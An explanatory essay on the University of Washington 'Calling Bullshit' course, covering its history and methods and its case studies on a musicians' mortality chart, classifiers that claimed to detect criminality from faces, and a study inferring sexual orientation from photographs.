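# The "Calling Bullshit" course at the University of Washington

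## How the course began and what it teaches

"Calling Bullshit" is an undergraduate course at the University of Washington on how to judge claims that people make with numbers, charts and algorithms. Carl Bergstrom, an evolutionary biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, designed the course and first taught it in spring 2017. Students need no background in mathematics or statistics. Most of the examples come from published science and press reports about it, and a few come from machine learning. Bergstrom and West put the lectures, reading list and case studies (short analyses of single claims) on a public website for anyone to use for free.

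### From a joke to a permanent course

West was a postdoctoral researcher in Bergstrom's laboratory before joining the university's Information School, according to the University of Washington Department of Biology. West told Wilson (2017), in an interview for *How Universities are Fighting Fake News*, that for a couple of years before the course began, the two emailed each other a growing number of examples of misinformation from the scientific literature and daily life. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Bergstrom and West say they began work on the course in 2015 out of frustration with how credulously the scientific and popular press reported research. They give the date partly to show that the course was not an attack on the Trump administration, though West acknowledged to Wilson that the 2016 election had been a catalyst.

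Bergstrom also argued, in the University of Washington's *Teaching skills to combat fake news and misinformation*, that science degrees teach the mechanics of a subject well but do not teach students to weigh arguments against each other. He said this leaves students most vulnerable when those arguments involve numbers.

According to Bergstrom's account in *How's Your BS Detector?* (Joseph, 2023), the idea for the course came from a joke. West mentioned a plan to teach a class on big data, the analysis of very large data sets. Bergstrom replied that he would then have to teach one calling bullshit on big data, and West offered to teach it with him. But Bergstrom was in the College of Arts and Sciences and West was in the Information School, and the university had no procedure for approving a course across the two.

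Accounts differ on what happened next. In Joseph's account, the pair gave up on the course and posted their syllabus online for a few friends and colleagues. According to reports from January 2017, they were still seeking approval. The Columbian's *Class on critical thinking about big data calls BS* describes them petitioning a faculty committee and building the website, and EdSurge's *BULL S%#@ COURSES* quotes a disclaimer on the syllabus that the course was proposed but not yet official. Perhaps an earlier attempt had failed and a new one was pending. The 2017 reports are more likely to be right about the course's status when the site appeared, because they were written at the time.

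The course website went live at midnight on 11 January 2017, and by morning "it was all over the whole planet", West told the Seattle Times, as reported in the University of Washington's *Overwhelming response, global press attention for new UW Information School course* (2017). Tens of thousands of people visited within days, and publishers offered book deals before the class began. Dozens of outlets, including National Public Radio and The New Yorker, covered the story, according to the University of Washington Information School's *'Calling Bullshit' makes an impact at schools across the country* (2017). The faculty committee asked West whether the title was too faddish. He replied that bullshit had been around a long time, and the committee approved a one-credit seminar for the spring.

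That pilot filled within one minute of registration opening. The University of Washington's *After much media attention, UW Information School's calling BS class begins* (2017) puts the enrollment limit at 160 students, and Bergstrom and West give the same number for the room's capacity in the spring 2017 version of *Frequently Asked Questions*. Bergstrom later gave Times Higher Education a figure of 180, and Joseph, also writing later, describes a lecture hall with 180 seats. The lower number is probably right because it comes from people who were filling the room at the time.

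At the first lecture, on 29 March 2017, West showed the class a graph of traffic to the course website and called it "explosive growth". The graph climbed from 100,000 views on 19 January to 250,000 on 22 February. The Herald's *Calling BS* (2017) describes how Bergstrom then took the microphone and objected. The vertical axis began at 100,000, which made the speed of the growth hard to judge. Worse, the graph plotted the running total of visitors, which would have kept rising even if interest in the site had been collapsing.

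A three-credit version followed that autumn, and by July 2018 the university had made the course a regular offering without the swear word in its title, according to MyNorthwest's *UW officially adopts course fighting fake news* (2018). Its official name is "Data Reasoning in a Digital World", and it has two numbers, INFO 270 and BIOL 270, one for each instructor's department. Bergstrom and West's *Syllabus* lists three credits, but that page is outdated. The current catalogue entry in the University of Washington's *Biology* lists four. The course was also offered for four credits in autumn 2022 and as recently as autumn 2025, according to the University of Washington Department of Biology's *BIOL 270 A* pages for those quarters.

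### What the word means

The course defines bullshit as words, figures or graphics meant to persuade by impressing or overwhelming an audience, with "a blatant disregard for truth and logical coherence". Bergstrom and West offer this definition as a first approximation in *Calling Bullshit*. They take the term and part of the idea from philosophy, and their original syllabus began with Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit" (Boing Boing, 2017).

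Frankfurt defines bullshit by its indifference to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Bergstrom and West keep this indifference in their definition but add that the bullshitter is trying to persuade an audience by making it feel outmatched. A careless remark over dinner can count as bullshit under Frankfurt's definition but fits theirs poorly. Their definition is a very good fit for a dense statistical chart that its maker never checked, and the course is mainly about such charts.

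Both definitions depend on someone's state of mind, which a reader looking at a chart cannot see. Bergstrom and West avoid this problem by treating the verb separately from the noun. Calling bullshit is what philosophers of language call a performative utterance, an act carried out by speaking, such as promising by saying "I promise". The speaker publicly repudiates something, which may be a lie, a trick or an injustice as well as bullshit itself. Bergstrom and West leave open whether an innocent mistake can be bullshit, but they are sure that one can *call* bullshit on it, whatever its author intended.

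The course depends heavily on that position, since many of its case studies concern researchers whose sincerity nobody doubts. But the noun "bullshit" implies bad faith, and a scientist who finds a paper written in good faith on a website called "Calling Bullshit" may not notice the distinction between the noun and the verb.

### The syllabus

Bergstrom and West set five learning objectives. A student who finishes the course should be able to:

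1. stay alert to bullshit in what they read and watch;
2. recognise it when they meet it;
3. work out exactly why a particular piece of it is bullshit;
4. give a statistician or fellow scientist a technical explanation of the fault;
5. give a "crystals-and-homeopathy aunt or casually racist uncle" an explanation that is accessible and persuasive.

The last two are separate skills because the explanation that satisfies a statistician will often leave the aunt unmoved.

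The syllabus on the website spreads this over twelve week-long modules. The pilot squeezed it into ten hour-long lectures, which Calling Bullshit's *Videos* collects.

The opening modules cover what bullshit is, how to spot it and where it thrives, and train students to notice when something is off. Students learn that a claim that sounds too good or too bad to be true probably is. They learn to use Fermi estimation, a rough calculation from round numbers, to check whether a figure is of a plausible size. The GRIM test detects averages that are arithmetically impossible. For example, if twenty people answer in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 3.48.

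Four modules then teach students to reason from data. The module on causality covers correlations that arise because two things share a cause, such as statistics that seem to show that storks bring babies. The one on statistical traps includes the prosecutor's fallacy, which Bergstrom thinks may be among the most important topics in the course. This fallacy comes from ignoring the base rate, which is how common something is in the population before any test. Suppose a forensic test wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. In a city of a million people, it will match about a hundred innocent people and one culprit. A match alone therefore means there is about a 1 in 100 chance that the suspect is guilty, though a prosecutor might suggest that guilt is nearly certain.

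The module on visualisation teaches students to read axes. Bergstrom's rule is that bar charts should include zero, while line graphs need not and often should not. The main cautionary example in the module on big data is Google Flu Trends, which tracked influenza through people's searches. Long (2017), in *'Calling BS' class at UW popular*, reported from the lecture that the service seemed to spot outbreaks up to two weeks before they appeared in official figures, but then overestimated cases most of the time, once by more than 50 percent. The same lecture included a segment on racial and gender bias in algorithms.

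Two modules cover science as an institution. Journals prefer positive results, so the published record can mislead even when every scientist involved is competent and honest. Some publishers will also print nearly anything for a fee. The remaining modules cover fake news, the ethics of calling bullshit and how to refute it, and they prepare students to argue in public.

The final lecture gives four rules for refuting bullshit: be correct, be charitable, be clear, and admit fault. Being correct means checking one's own case before attacking someone else's. Being charitable means allowing that the other person may have made an honest error. Clarity matters because a refutation that nobody follows changes no minds. Critics who turn out to be wrong must say so. The instructors make some effort to follow these rules. They invite the researchers they criticise to reply, and they post the replies.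 In the fourth lecture, West called bullshit on a figure in Bergstrom's own textbook.

### The black box method

The course's central theme is that a person can often refute a technical claim without understanding the technique. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) explains most fully how this works. Someone making a quantitative argument assembles data and feeds it into some analytic machinery, such as a statistical test or a learning algorithm. They usually then draw a conclusion from the results or use them to justify a decision.

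Bergstrom and West depict the algorithm behind a claim as a black box. Its complexity deters people who might otherwise object, since few have the graduate training to understand how it works. They advise critics to leave the box closed and ask whether the data going in are biased or unfit for the purpose, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. To test the conclusion alone, a critic can assume for the sake of argument that the data are sound and the algorithm worked correctly, then ask whether a more mundane explanation would produce the same results.

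West told the class, "Garbage in, garbage out." Long's report gives an example of such bad input. In Google's collection of scanned books, the 11th of every month except September appears less often than almost any other day. This is because the scanning software often misread the number 11 as a pair of capital Is or lower-case Ls, or as the letter n, though one could invent many cultural theories to explain the pattern. The counting was correct, but the scanned text already contained these errors.

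The method needs a few more terms when the black box is a machine learning system. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to sort new cases into categories. For example, a classifier might have to tell apples from pears using training photographs in which all the apples are on a wooden table and all the pears are on a white cloth. The program may score perfectly by learning to recognise the table. The background is a confound, a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that could produce the same result. Anyone can find it by looking at the photographs, without knowing how the program works.

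Overfitting is a different fault, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training data that do not hold for new cases. A classifier trained on only ten apples might memorise the bruise on each one, classify those ten correctly and fail on the eleventh. Looking through the training photographs will not reveal this. Researchers usually check for overfitting by testing the classifier on examples that were not in its training data, and an outsider has to rely on them to have done that properly.

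Bergstrom and West concede that their method has limits. In *Criminal machine learning*, a Calling Bullshit case study of a 2016 paper on recognising criminals by their faces, they acknowledge that some faults lie in the algorithm itself and take a specialist to find. They believe the training data are to blame more often. They may well be right, but the case studies can't establish this, because Bergstrom and West chose them to teach particular lessons, not as a representative sample of bad claims.

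### The chart in which rappers die young

The method works just as well when no AI is involved. The course website's index, *Case Studies*, rates both of its machine learning examples "basic" and a chart about musicians' deaths "intermediate".

The chart, which spread on social media in March 2015, plotted the average age at death of popular musicians by genre. It came from an article by Professor Dianna Kenny on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Blues, jazz and gospel performers appeared to live fairly long lives, while rap and hip-hop musicians appeared to die at about 30, half the age in most other genres.

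Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality* recounts that the size of the gap first aroused suspicion. A difference of 5 or 10 percent would not have. The explanation is that rap was less than 40 years old as a genre and few performers start late, so the data could include few rap stars who had died old. Someone who was 20 in 1980 would have turned 55 in 2015, when the chart came out, and 57 in 2017, when the class discussed it. Any such performer who had already died had therefore died at 57 or younger. Most rap stars were still alive, and the chart leaves out those who will die old. Statisticians call such data right-censored because the study ends before many of its subjects have reached the outcome.

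Suppose, for example, that jazz musicians born in 1900 and rappers born in 1970 had the same lifespans. By 2015 the jazz musicians would all be dead, and their average age at death would cover everyone from those who died at 25 to those who lived to 95. But the data would include only the rappers who had died by 45. Rap would look far deadlier than jazz even though the two were equally safe. The real chart has the pattern this effect would produce, with age at death falling steadily as the genres get newer, from rock through disco, punk and metal to rap.

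Newspapers made the problem worse. A Washington Post blog reported average age at death as life expectancy, which is a different quantity because it also accounts for people who are still living. The mistake is easy to make, and Joseph's article about the course in the university's own magazine repeats it.

Kenny had acknowledged the problem in the original article, calling it a confound and explaining that musicians in newer genres "have not had the same opportunity to live a full lifespan", but the chart circulated without this caveat. In a reply that Bergstrom and West posted under their case study, Kenny accepted their technical points but was dismayed by their treatment of the article. Kenny wrote that an actuary had checked the analyses and corrected for the censoring, and that many readers would never reach the concession, late in the case study, that the findings broadly held.

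The scholarly version of the research, *Life expectancy and cause of death in popular musicians* (2016), found overall death rates about twice those of the general population, and more homicides than expected in six of fourteen genres, particularly hip-hop and rap. Popular musicians do seem to die younger, and rappers do face a special danger. But the chart is not sound evidence for the size of the difference between genres, and it could not support Kenny's claim to the Washington Post that going into rap, hip-hop or punk was more hazardous than war. A student who concluded that rap is as safe as any other career would have learned the wrong lesson, since showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false.

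### Does the course teach people to bullshit?

Learning how the musicians' chart misleads also teaches someone how to make a similar one. Bergstrom and West raise this objection themselves and admit that research on bullshit, like research on biological weapons, is never purely defensive.

Brandolini's principle, named after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, is that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more effort than producing it. If a false claim takes an hour to make and ten hours to refute, honest people need to outnumber deceivers by about ten to one to keep up. Teaching everybody the tricks deceivers use would then seem to add more bullshit to the world than it removes.

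They answer that this objection treats the ratio as fixed, even though the course changes the skills that determine it. Bullshit spreads easily when people do not expect it and is hard to get rid of when they do not know how to refute it. Better training in spotting and refuting it should lower the ratio.

The point about expectation seems to me the stronger half of the reply, because it does not require anyone to refute anything.

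A reader can distrust a running total on sight with almost no effort, and its maker then loses part of the audience. People who are better at refuting claims also help, but refuting a claim will still usually take longer than making it.

One class exercise offers some limited evidence on the matter. West told MyNorthwest that the instructors divide the class into three groups and give them all the same World Health Organization data. One group has to use it to argue that American healthcare is the best in the world, another that it is the worst, and the third has to be as neutral as possible. West said the students could not believe how easy it was to cherry-pick, and were afterwards very sceptical of any graph the instructors showed them. This is a teacher's impression, not a measurement. It is also consistent with both the objection and the reply, since the students had just made two sets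 of slanted graphics and found it easy.

Students can also become too sceptical. A student who concludes that every graph is misleading is no better at telling good evidence from bad, and West told MyNorthwest that teaching people to think that way would be "giving up". The neutral group's task counters this by making students look for an answer that the data support. West thought that task was the hardest of the three.

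## The 2016 claim that faces reveal criminals

In November 2016 two engineering researchers, Wu and Zhang, posted a paper online, "Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images", which claimed that a computer could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Bergstrom and West used it to demonstrate the black box method the following April, in the first run of the course. Wu and Zhang later added a reply to their critics at the front of the paper, and the combined document is now titled *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016).

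Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, is ancient. Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century Italian doctor, tried to make a science of it. He studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and decided that they were born criminal, and that their jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears showed it. According to *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020), later scholars discredited this research because it lacked valid control groups to compare the criminals with. Wu and Zhang did have a comparison group, and most of the argument about their paper concerns where they got it.

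### The photographs and the classifiers

The photographs show 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. Wu and Zhang used a web crawler to collect photos of 1,126 "non-criminals", including waiters, drivers, doctors and professors. About half of these men had university degrees. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose photos Chinese police had published. A city police department supplied photos of the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stress that the photos of "criminals" were ordinary ID photos, not mugshots.

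The paper describes these 730 men inconsistently. It lists 235 violent offenders and 536 non-violent ones, which makes 771. Perhaps 41 men fell into both groups, or one figure is a misprint, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the results. A more important inconsistency is that the paper calls 330 of the men suspects in one place and the whole group convicted criminals in another.

Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, turned it grey and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of a face, k-nearest neighbours gives a face the label of the faces most like it, a support vector machine separates the two groups with a boundary, and a convolutional neural network learns its own features from the pixels. They tested each classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, splitting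 the photographs into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part had been used for testing.

The neural network did best, with 89.51% accuracy. Guessing could have achieved at most 61%, by calling every man a non-criminal, because 61% of the photographs showed non-criminals. Three of the classifiers scored between 79% and 84% when given only the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.

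Wu and Zhang then looked for the parts of the face that differed between the groups and settled on three measurements. They rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | Criminals (mean) | Non-criminals (mean) | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.581 | 0.486 | 19.6% larger | 0.65 |
| Angle from the nose tip to the mouth corners | 0.296 | 0.386 | 23.4% smaller | 0.72 |
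| Distance between the inner eye corners | 0.389 | 0.412 | 5.6% smaller | 0.18 |

The paper's text swaps the first two percentages, as dividing its own means shows. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported variances. Even the largest difference is less than one standard deviation, so many men in each group have the lip or the angle that supposedly marks the other group.

Wu and Zhang also reported a "law of normality", meaning that the non-criminals' faces resembled each other more than the criminals' faces did. They claimed that a classifier has an advantage over human judges because it has "no biases whatsoever due to past experience, race, religion" and so on, and never gets tired. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, called the paper "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals*.

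### The course's three objections

Bergstrom and West begin with the source of the photographs. The non-criminals' pictures came from websites, where the man himself or his employer had probably chosen a flattering one. The criminals' pictures were ID photos from police files, which nobody had chosen to be flattering. The two sets of photographs therefore differ in how they were selected, as well as in whose faces they show.

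This kind of difference can matter a lot. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed from dating-site photographs whether someone was rich, and were right about 57% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.5% with photographs taken under standardised conditions, which suggests that most of the useful cues had come from the photographs rather than the faces.

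The second objection is that conviction is a poor proxy for crime. If judges and juries are more likely to convict men who look a certain way, a classifier trained on convicts will learn to recognize that look. There is decent evidence of this bias. Funk, Walker and Todorov note in *Modelling perceptions of criminality and remorse from faces* that faces people perceive as criminal are more often picked from police line-ups and receive more guilty verdicts. Medical Xpress' *The trustworthiness of an inmate's face may seal his fate* (2015) reports that Florida inmates with untrustworthy-looking faces were more likely to have been sentenced to death, even among those later exonerated. Bergstrom and West concede that Chinese courts work differently from American ones, so the bias may not carry over in the same form.

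In their third objection, Bergstrom and West propose that the non-criminals were smiling in their website photos and the criminals were not smiling in their ID photos. A smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip, which widens the angle at the nose and reduces the lip's curvature. Those are the two largest differences in the table. A classifier that learned them would be detecting an expression rather than the structure of a face. Students tend to enjoy this objection because they can test it in a mirror.

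A writer for McGill University's Office for Science and Society tried something similar with a physiognomy app for the article *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*. The app's result changed from a "bear" to a "horse" when the writer smiled, although the clothes and lighting stayed the same.

But the evidence for the smile hypothesis is thin. The paper prints six sample faces, three from each group, and Bergstrom and West see frowns on the criminals and faint smiles on the others. They see the same contrast in the composite faces that Wu and Zhang made by averaging each group, although Wu and Zhang call those composites "hardly distinguishable". Bergstrom and West acknowledge that the six faces may not be representative, and they had no access to the rest. Something besides smiling may also separate the groups, because the distance between the eyes differs too, and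 a smile doesn't change it. The means differ only slightly, but the Hellinger distance, which compares the whole spread of values on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is 0.30 for eye distance, close to the 0.32 for lip curvature.

The case study's claim that the algorithm is only detecting which set a photograph came from goes further than its evidence. The evidence shows that a mundane explanation fits the published results at least as well as Wu and Zhang's explanation does. That leaves the paper's conclusion unsupported, because Wu and Zhang had the burden of ruling out the mundane explanation.

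### Wu and Zhang's reply

In a letter that Bergstrom and West posted under the case study, Wu and Zhang say that they did control for smiling and sadness, but not for subtler differences, such as that between a relaxed face and a strained one. Their Chinese students and colleagues could not see smiles in the composites even when told to look for them, only faces that were "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang suggest that the disagreement may be cultural, a suggestion Bergstrom and West found intriguing.

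That may well be true, but it doesn't support the paper's claim much. Relaxation is also temporary, and a man posing for a company website has more reason to look relaxed than one posing for an ID card.

In their reply, Wu and Zhang confirm that the two sets of photographs came from different sources. They explain that the government issued all the criminals' photographs, while organisations such as law firms and real estate companies took most of the others for their websites. Their aim is to show that the pictures were neither mugshots nor selfies.

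Wu and Zhang concede two errors. They call taking a court conviction at face value "a serious oversight on our part", and they say they could not control for social class because they had no access to the relevant records. They expect that their accuracy would drop if they could. Other critics had complained that white-collared shirts appeared in only some of the pictures. Wu and Zhang reply that the classifiers were given only cropped faces, as Bergstrom and West had assumed.

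Wu and Zhang also say their only motive was to find out whether a machine could learn humanlike first impressions of strangers. This is harder to accept, because they trained the classifiers on police records rather than on anybody's impressions, and they originally concluded that such classifiers can make "reliable inference on criminality". They also asked 50 Chinese students to judge seven composite faces, and the students' intuitions broadly agreed with the labels. This suggests that the two sets of pictures looked different to people as well, which a difference in facial expression would also explain.

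### Why shuffled labels do not settle it

Wu and Zhang rely most on a test that they accuse their critics of ignoring. They randomly relabeled the same photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal" and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They repeated the test on other sets of 1,500 photographs, of Chinese women and of white men and women, and no classifier correctly identified more than 53% of the faces with the positive label.

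This is a reasonable answer to the charge of overfitting. If their procedure could get a high score by fitting accidental details, it should have been able to do so with random labels too. Cross-validation had already made overfitting an unlikely explanation, and Bergstrom and West never thought it was the problem.

The test can't show whether the classifier relied on the confound, though. In the real data, every photograph labelled "criminal" comes from a police source and every one labelled "non-criminal" comes from the web. After the shuffle, about half of the photographs from each source carry each label, so neither the source nor a smile helps predict the label. A classifier that had relied entirely on smiles would therefore drop to 50% accuracy, as would one that had relied on bone structure.

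Wu and Zhang conclude that only the "intrinsic separability" of the two sets of photographs can explain the jump from 48% to 89.5%. They are right that the sets are separable. The blog Prawns and Probability accepted this in December 2016, but asked why particular men had ended up in each set.

Their other checks have the same limitation. They added enough visual noise to mask any trace of the camera, and the neural network still scored 76.9%. This is fair evidence that cameras were not the main cause, but the noise does not hide the shape of a mouth. They also took four casual photographs of each of ten students and found that the classifiers gave consistent results more than 83% of the time. A classifier that had learned to recognise a type of photograph would also be consistent here, because all forty pictures were casual snapshots.

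A better test would have used government portraits for both groups, though it might have been hard to carry out. Wu and Zhang liken the criminals' pictures to driving licence portraits, which law-abiding men also have. If the classifier had still separated the groups, it would have been much harder to dismiss.

### What a positive result would mean

In their reply, Wu and Zhang also make a point about base rates that many journalists had missed. They take China's crime rate to be 0.36% and assume that their classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else.

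In a group of 100,000 men, about 360 would be offenders, and the classifier would flag 320 of them. It would also flag 7% of the other 99,640, which is 6,975 men. The police would have a list of 7,295 names, of which 4.4% belong to offenders.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate. If 5% of the men were offenders, about 40% of the flags would be correct. But crime is rare enough in most populations that most flags would be wrong, and Wu and Zhang use this point to argue against any practical use of their method.

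Wu and Zhang also hope that the drop "from 89% to 4.39%" will put their critics at ease, but the calculation assumes that the 89% holds for the general population. If it did, a man flagged by the classifier would be about twelve times as likely to be an offender as a man picked at random, and it would be an astonishing discovery that faces carried that much information. The critics object that the 89% describes only two collections of photographs. Suppose the classifier has just learned to tell website portraits from police-file portraits. Given 100,000 driving licence photographs, it would flag offenders and everyone else at the same rate, and 0.36% of the people it flagged would be offenders, the same share as in the whole population.

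### The claim returns in 2020

In 2020 the *Journal of Big Data* published a paper with an even higher figure, 97%, from a neural network trained on 10,000 faces. Hashemi and Hall soon withdrew it because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. *Retraction Note* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) gives only this reason and does not mention that anything was wrong with the 97% figure.

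Bowyer and colleagues, a group of computer vision researchers, show in detail that the two sets of photographs in Hashemi and Hall's study were made differently. All 5,000 "criminal" faces came from one American government collection of mugshots, while all 5,000 "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections. The mugshots were printed photographs that had been digitised with one model of camera, while the others were taken directly of live people. The two sets also used different file formats. Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the conditions differed, but thought the effect might be slight. A mugshot records an arrest, so some of the "criminals" may never have been found guilty of anything.

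Bowyer and colleagues then ran the experiment that Bergstrom and West could not. They took 1,721 faces from the same mugshot collection and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research set, and trained a fairly simple classifier on 60% of them. It told the two collections apart with 95.86% accuracy on the remaining 40%. They also tested it on 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicts, and it labelled 63% of those faces criminal.

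The first result shows how easily a classifier can score well when labels and sources coincide, and the second shows how well such a classifier does on new photographs. Neither proves what Wu and Zhang's classifiers had learned, because their pictures were different and more carefully prepared. The experiment is close to decisive for Hashemi and Hall, whose mugshots came from the same source.

The same paper argues that identifying criminals from their faces cannot work even in principle. Someone building a classifier might have five photographs of one person, taken before any thought of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. They would have to decide which of these to label "criminal". Labelling all five assumes that people are born criminal, and changing the label partway assumes that a decision, an act or a verdict alters the face. Laws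 also vary, so a marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state and not in another.

This rules out the idea of a criminal face, but faces and convictions could still be correlated. If courts are harder on people who look untrustworthy, faces will predict convictions a little, even if nobody is born a criminal. Bowyer and colleagues mention a 2018 Cornell study by C. E. Royer in which people viewed photographs from a single source and picked out the convicted with low accuracy, though better than chance. That is roughly what one would expect if a small effect of this kind exists and most of the 89% or 97% accuracy came from differences between the photographs rather than the faces.

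Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict criminality from a face "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and was meant to help the police. Two professors and a doctoral student who had served in the New York police created the software. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020) preserves the press release.

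Experts quickly backed an open letter to the publisher, Springer Nature. Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals* reported over 500 backers, and The Financial Gazette's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* reported 1,700. The university took the press release down. Springer said it would not publish the paper, which had failed peer review, according to a report cited in MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. The letter's organisers objected chiefly to the harm that publication could do. Unlike the black box method, that objection does not require seeing the training data.

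### Faces and character in 2026

Researchers are still connecting faces to conduct, but much of the recent work studies how people and AI models judge faces. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a system that infers personality from a face, and states that its outputs reflect the impressions people form rather than the person's actual personality. Wu and Zhang later said they had been attempting something similar. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports that popular chatbots judge people's trustworthiness and likely criminality from arbitrary features. This finding does not establish whether the chatbots' judgements are correct.

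Some studies do concern real conduct or beliefs, but their effects are small. *One measurable feature of a leader's face* (Dolan, 2026) states in its headline that the feature "predicted" whether leaders would start a military conflict, but according to its summary, leaders with wider faces were slightly more likely to do so. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces* describes a test on standardised, neutral photographs, the sort of control that Wu and Zhang lacked. The correlation between predicted and actual political orientation was 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation.

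In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to alter computer-generated faces to look like people with or without a criminal record. The models complied more than 97% of the time. A classifier could tell the two sets of pictures apart with 71% to 77% accuracy for Google's model and 86% to 87% for OpenAI's. When both sets came from the same request, accuracy was around 50%.

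This design removes source as a confound, because the same model produced both sets of faces in the same way and only the request differed. But it uses no real offenders. The faces are all generated, so the classifier detects the image model's stereotype of a criminal, with nearly the accuracy that Wu and Zhang reported.

In 2020, Bowyer and colleagues suggested how to run a convincing test on real people. Researchers could photograph identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or crop pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photograph. Someone else would hold the test pictures so that the researchers could not keep adjusting their classifier until it scored well. Bowyer's group wrote that no persuasive experiment had yet emerged, and the 2026 work does not appear to provide one.

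## Sexual orientation from photographs, and bias in algorithms

In September 2017, ten months after the criminality paper appeared, The Economist and The Guardian reported that a neural network could determine from photographs whether people were gay. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University conducted the study, which the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published in 2018. Bergstrom and West had already responded in September 2017 with a case study on the Calling Bullshit website. They had criticized the criminality paper mainly for its photographs, but this time they assumed that the data were sound, that the network worked and that the results would hold up in a new sample. They disputed the conclusions that the network detected facial features people cannot see and that hormones before birth had caused those features.

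### What the network did

Wang and Kosinski used photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women from an American dating website. Half were gay and half straight, by their own account, and all were white. The researchers turned each face into a long list of numbers using VGGFace, a neural network that others had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. They then used logistic regression to find which patterns in the numbers were associated with being gay. This description comes from *A Replication Study*, the master's thesis for which Leuner (2019) rebuilt the system.

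The study's scores measure how often the classifier, given one gay and one straight person, rates the gay person as more likely to be gay. Guessing would score 50%.

| Who judged, and from what | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| Classifier, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five photographs | 91% | 83% |

Bergstrom and West note that the paper calls this score "accuracy", which is not quite right and has confused people on both sides. Critics complained that calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time, since about 7% of men are gay, and that this beats 91%. Kosinski and Wang accept the comparison in *Author Note* (2022), a set of answers to critics, but they didn't need to, because the 91% is for pairs of men while the 93% is for individuals.

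Wang and Kosinski imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and report that 23 of the 30 men with the highest scores would be gay. Labeling only those 30 as gay would mislabel 7 straight men and miss 47 gay men, so the classifier would be right about 946 men, or 94.6%. Labeling the top 100 as gay would be less accurate, since 47 of them would be gay and 53 straight.

### Can the machine see what people cannot?

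The paper's abstract claims that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive and interpret. Bergstrom and West reply that the comparison was unfair because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs, while the human judges had no practice. Wang and Kosinski had hired the judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

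They compare this to blackjack. Suppose a program watches a blackjack table through a camera, learns the game, and then beats untrained people. The people can see the cards but make bad bets, so it would be silly to conclude that the program can see marks on the backs of the cards. Similarly, someone looking at two photographs may notice a baseball cap, glasses and sideburns, but have little idea how much these details, separately or together, should shift the odds. Computers are good at that kind of calculation.

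The comparison shows that the experiment could not distinguish a failure to see the cues from a failure to interpret them. It does not prove that people can see every cue the classifier used. The abstract does include the phrase "perceived and interpreted", and untrained judges clearly interpreted the photographs badly. But the claim was about what the human brain *can* do, and to support it Wang and Kosinski would have needed judges who, like the classifier, had practised on labelled photographs.

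### The hormone theory

The prenatal hormone theory holds that male fetuses exposed to too little of certain hormones, and female fetuses exposed to too much, are more likely to become gay adults. The same hormones shape the face, so the theory predicts that gay men tend to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and that lesbians tend to have wider jaws and shorter noses than straight women. Wang and Kosinski reported this pattern and concluded that it gave the theory "strong support".

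Bergstrom and West doubt that the study measured the shape of faces. A photograph is flat, and its subject chose the lighting, the angle, the haircut and which picture to use. The two would want three-dimensional scans made in a laboratory.

They also distrust the paper's most striking illustration, which shows average gay and straight faces with visibly different outlines. Wang and Kosinski made each average face from the 100 people whom the classifier rated most or least likely to be gay, and the outlines from 500. Using these extremes exaggerates the difference. If the average heights in two towns differed by a centimetre, comparing the hundred tallest people in one with the hundred shortest in the other would make the difference look much larger.

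As a control, Bergstrom and West propose splitting all the photographs into two pools at random, training the classifier to tell the pools apart, and making average faces from the people it classifies with the highest confidence. Any contrast between those faces would come from chance and from picking extremes, so it would give a baseline for judging the published faces. They do credit the paper with one relevant statistical result, a correlation between the "femininity" of faces and sexual orientation that was reliably different from zero.

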